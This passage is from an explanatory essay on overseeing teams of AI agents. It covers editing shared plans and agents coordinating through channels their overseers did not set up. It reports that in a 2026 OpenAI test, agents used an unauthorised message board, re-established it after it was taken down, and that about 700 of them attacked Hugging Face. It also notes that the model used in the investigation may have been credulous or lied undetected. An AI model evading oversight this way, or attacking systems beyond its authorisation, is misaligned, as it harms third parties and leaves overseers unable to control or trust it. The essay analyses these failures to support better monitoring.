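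In *Modifying plans*, another Cursor user complains of the reverse problem, that agents could not revise their own plans because the editor stored them outside the project's folder. An agent that tried would end up telling the user how to make the changes by hand. The user could ask for a plan inside the project's folder, where both people and agents could edit it more easily, but would then lose the button that starts the work. Storing plans separately might also have contributed to the problem with the corrected paths, though neither thread establishes this.

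These threads can't show how often edits fail. The number of reports depends on several things besides the failure rate:

Reports = edits × share that fail × share of failures noticed × share of noticed failures reported.

The number of bug reports doesn't show how often edits fail. In an invented example, users notice half of all failures and report 2% of those they notice. If they make 10,000 edits and 5% fail, they will file about five reports. If they make 100,000 edits and 0.5% fail, they will also file about five, although edits fail a tenth as often. Users also have little reason to report an edit that worked. The report about the corrected paths concerns an October 2025 build of the editor, so it may not describe how the editor works now. It does show that an edit can look correct to the person who made it and still fail to change what a new agent does.

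### When agents coordinate elsewhere

Even if every edit to the shared record worked, agents might also be taking instructions from somewhere else, as they normally do in some systems. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes how he runs a small software company with AI agents. The shared record is on GitHub, where an issue sets out what each agent should achieve. The agents also message one another, and Groth gives most of his instructions by talking to an orchestrator for each area of the business. If he edited an issue without telling the orchestrator, the agent might receive messages that conflicted with the new text. He doesn't report testing whether this happens.

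In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were not supposed to communicate coordinated through an unauthorised channel during a test of their ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI normally intends to keep its agents isolated from one another in training and testing, but in some cases it lets them communicate and delegate work.

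Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

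Agents also used the board to assign work to each other. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* summarises the investigators' findings. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those posted while it was active, and agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Nine of the 30 agents whose records were sampled had received work that traced back to that agent. The board therefore served as a shared plan for at least some of the group, although OpenAI had not set it up.

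The lesson for overseers is that agents may coordinate through a different record from the one an overseer can edit. The incident does not show that editing a plan fails, because nobody was testing that. If OpenAI had given these agents an official task list and someone had changed it, the agents might have followed the change, ignored it, or discussed it on the board.

Overseers who find a second channel may still fail to stop agents from using it. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI took down and rebuilt the service the agents had been using to communicate, but the agents found another way and were exchanging messages again by 8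 July.

A board of this size is also hard for people to read. At one minute each, 70,000 messages and files would take a person almost 1,170 hours, or about 29 working weeks. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they did not notice it lying but were not confident they would have caught it. Wijk found its analysis "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An overseer who asks a model to summarise a busy task list could have the same problem, since the summary may repeat the agents' unchecked claims about their own work.

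OpenAI also controlled the terms of the investigation. The Indian Express describes its scope as the single week of the attack, while Wijk and colleagues give it as 26 June to 13 July. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers about two months, but in less depth, and the company was reporting on its own failure. Both reports drew on OpenAI's records, so their agreement about the main events is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

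The circumstances were also extreme. The test ran with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure the agents' capabilities, and many of the agents believed their assigned tasks were impossible. This belief gave them a reason to look for help elsewhere, which a coding team with a workable task list would not have. The incident is good evidence that a large group of agents can coordinate through a record its overseers did not provide, but it doesn't show how often ordinary agent teams do so.

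Overseers of ordinary teams can at least monitor and restrict the channels they know about. In Claude Code, each agent's messages arrive in a file on the user's computer. The software labels messages that come from another agent, and an agent can't grant permissions on the user's behalf. In one mode, a separate model also reviews each message and can block it before delivery. None of these measures would reveal a channel outside the software. To look for one, an investigator could compare the agents' actions with the recorded tasks and messages. If several agents start the same unlisted work within minutes of each other, they may be sharing instructions the overseer hasn't seen, or they may have found the same problem independently.
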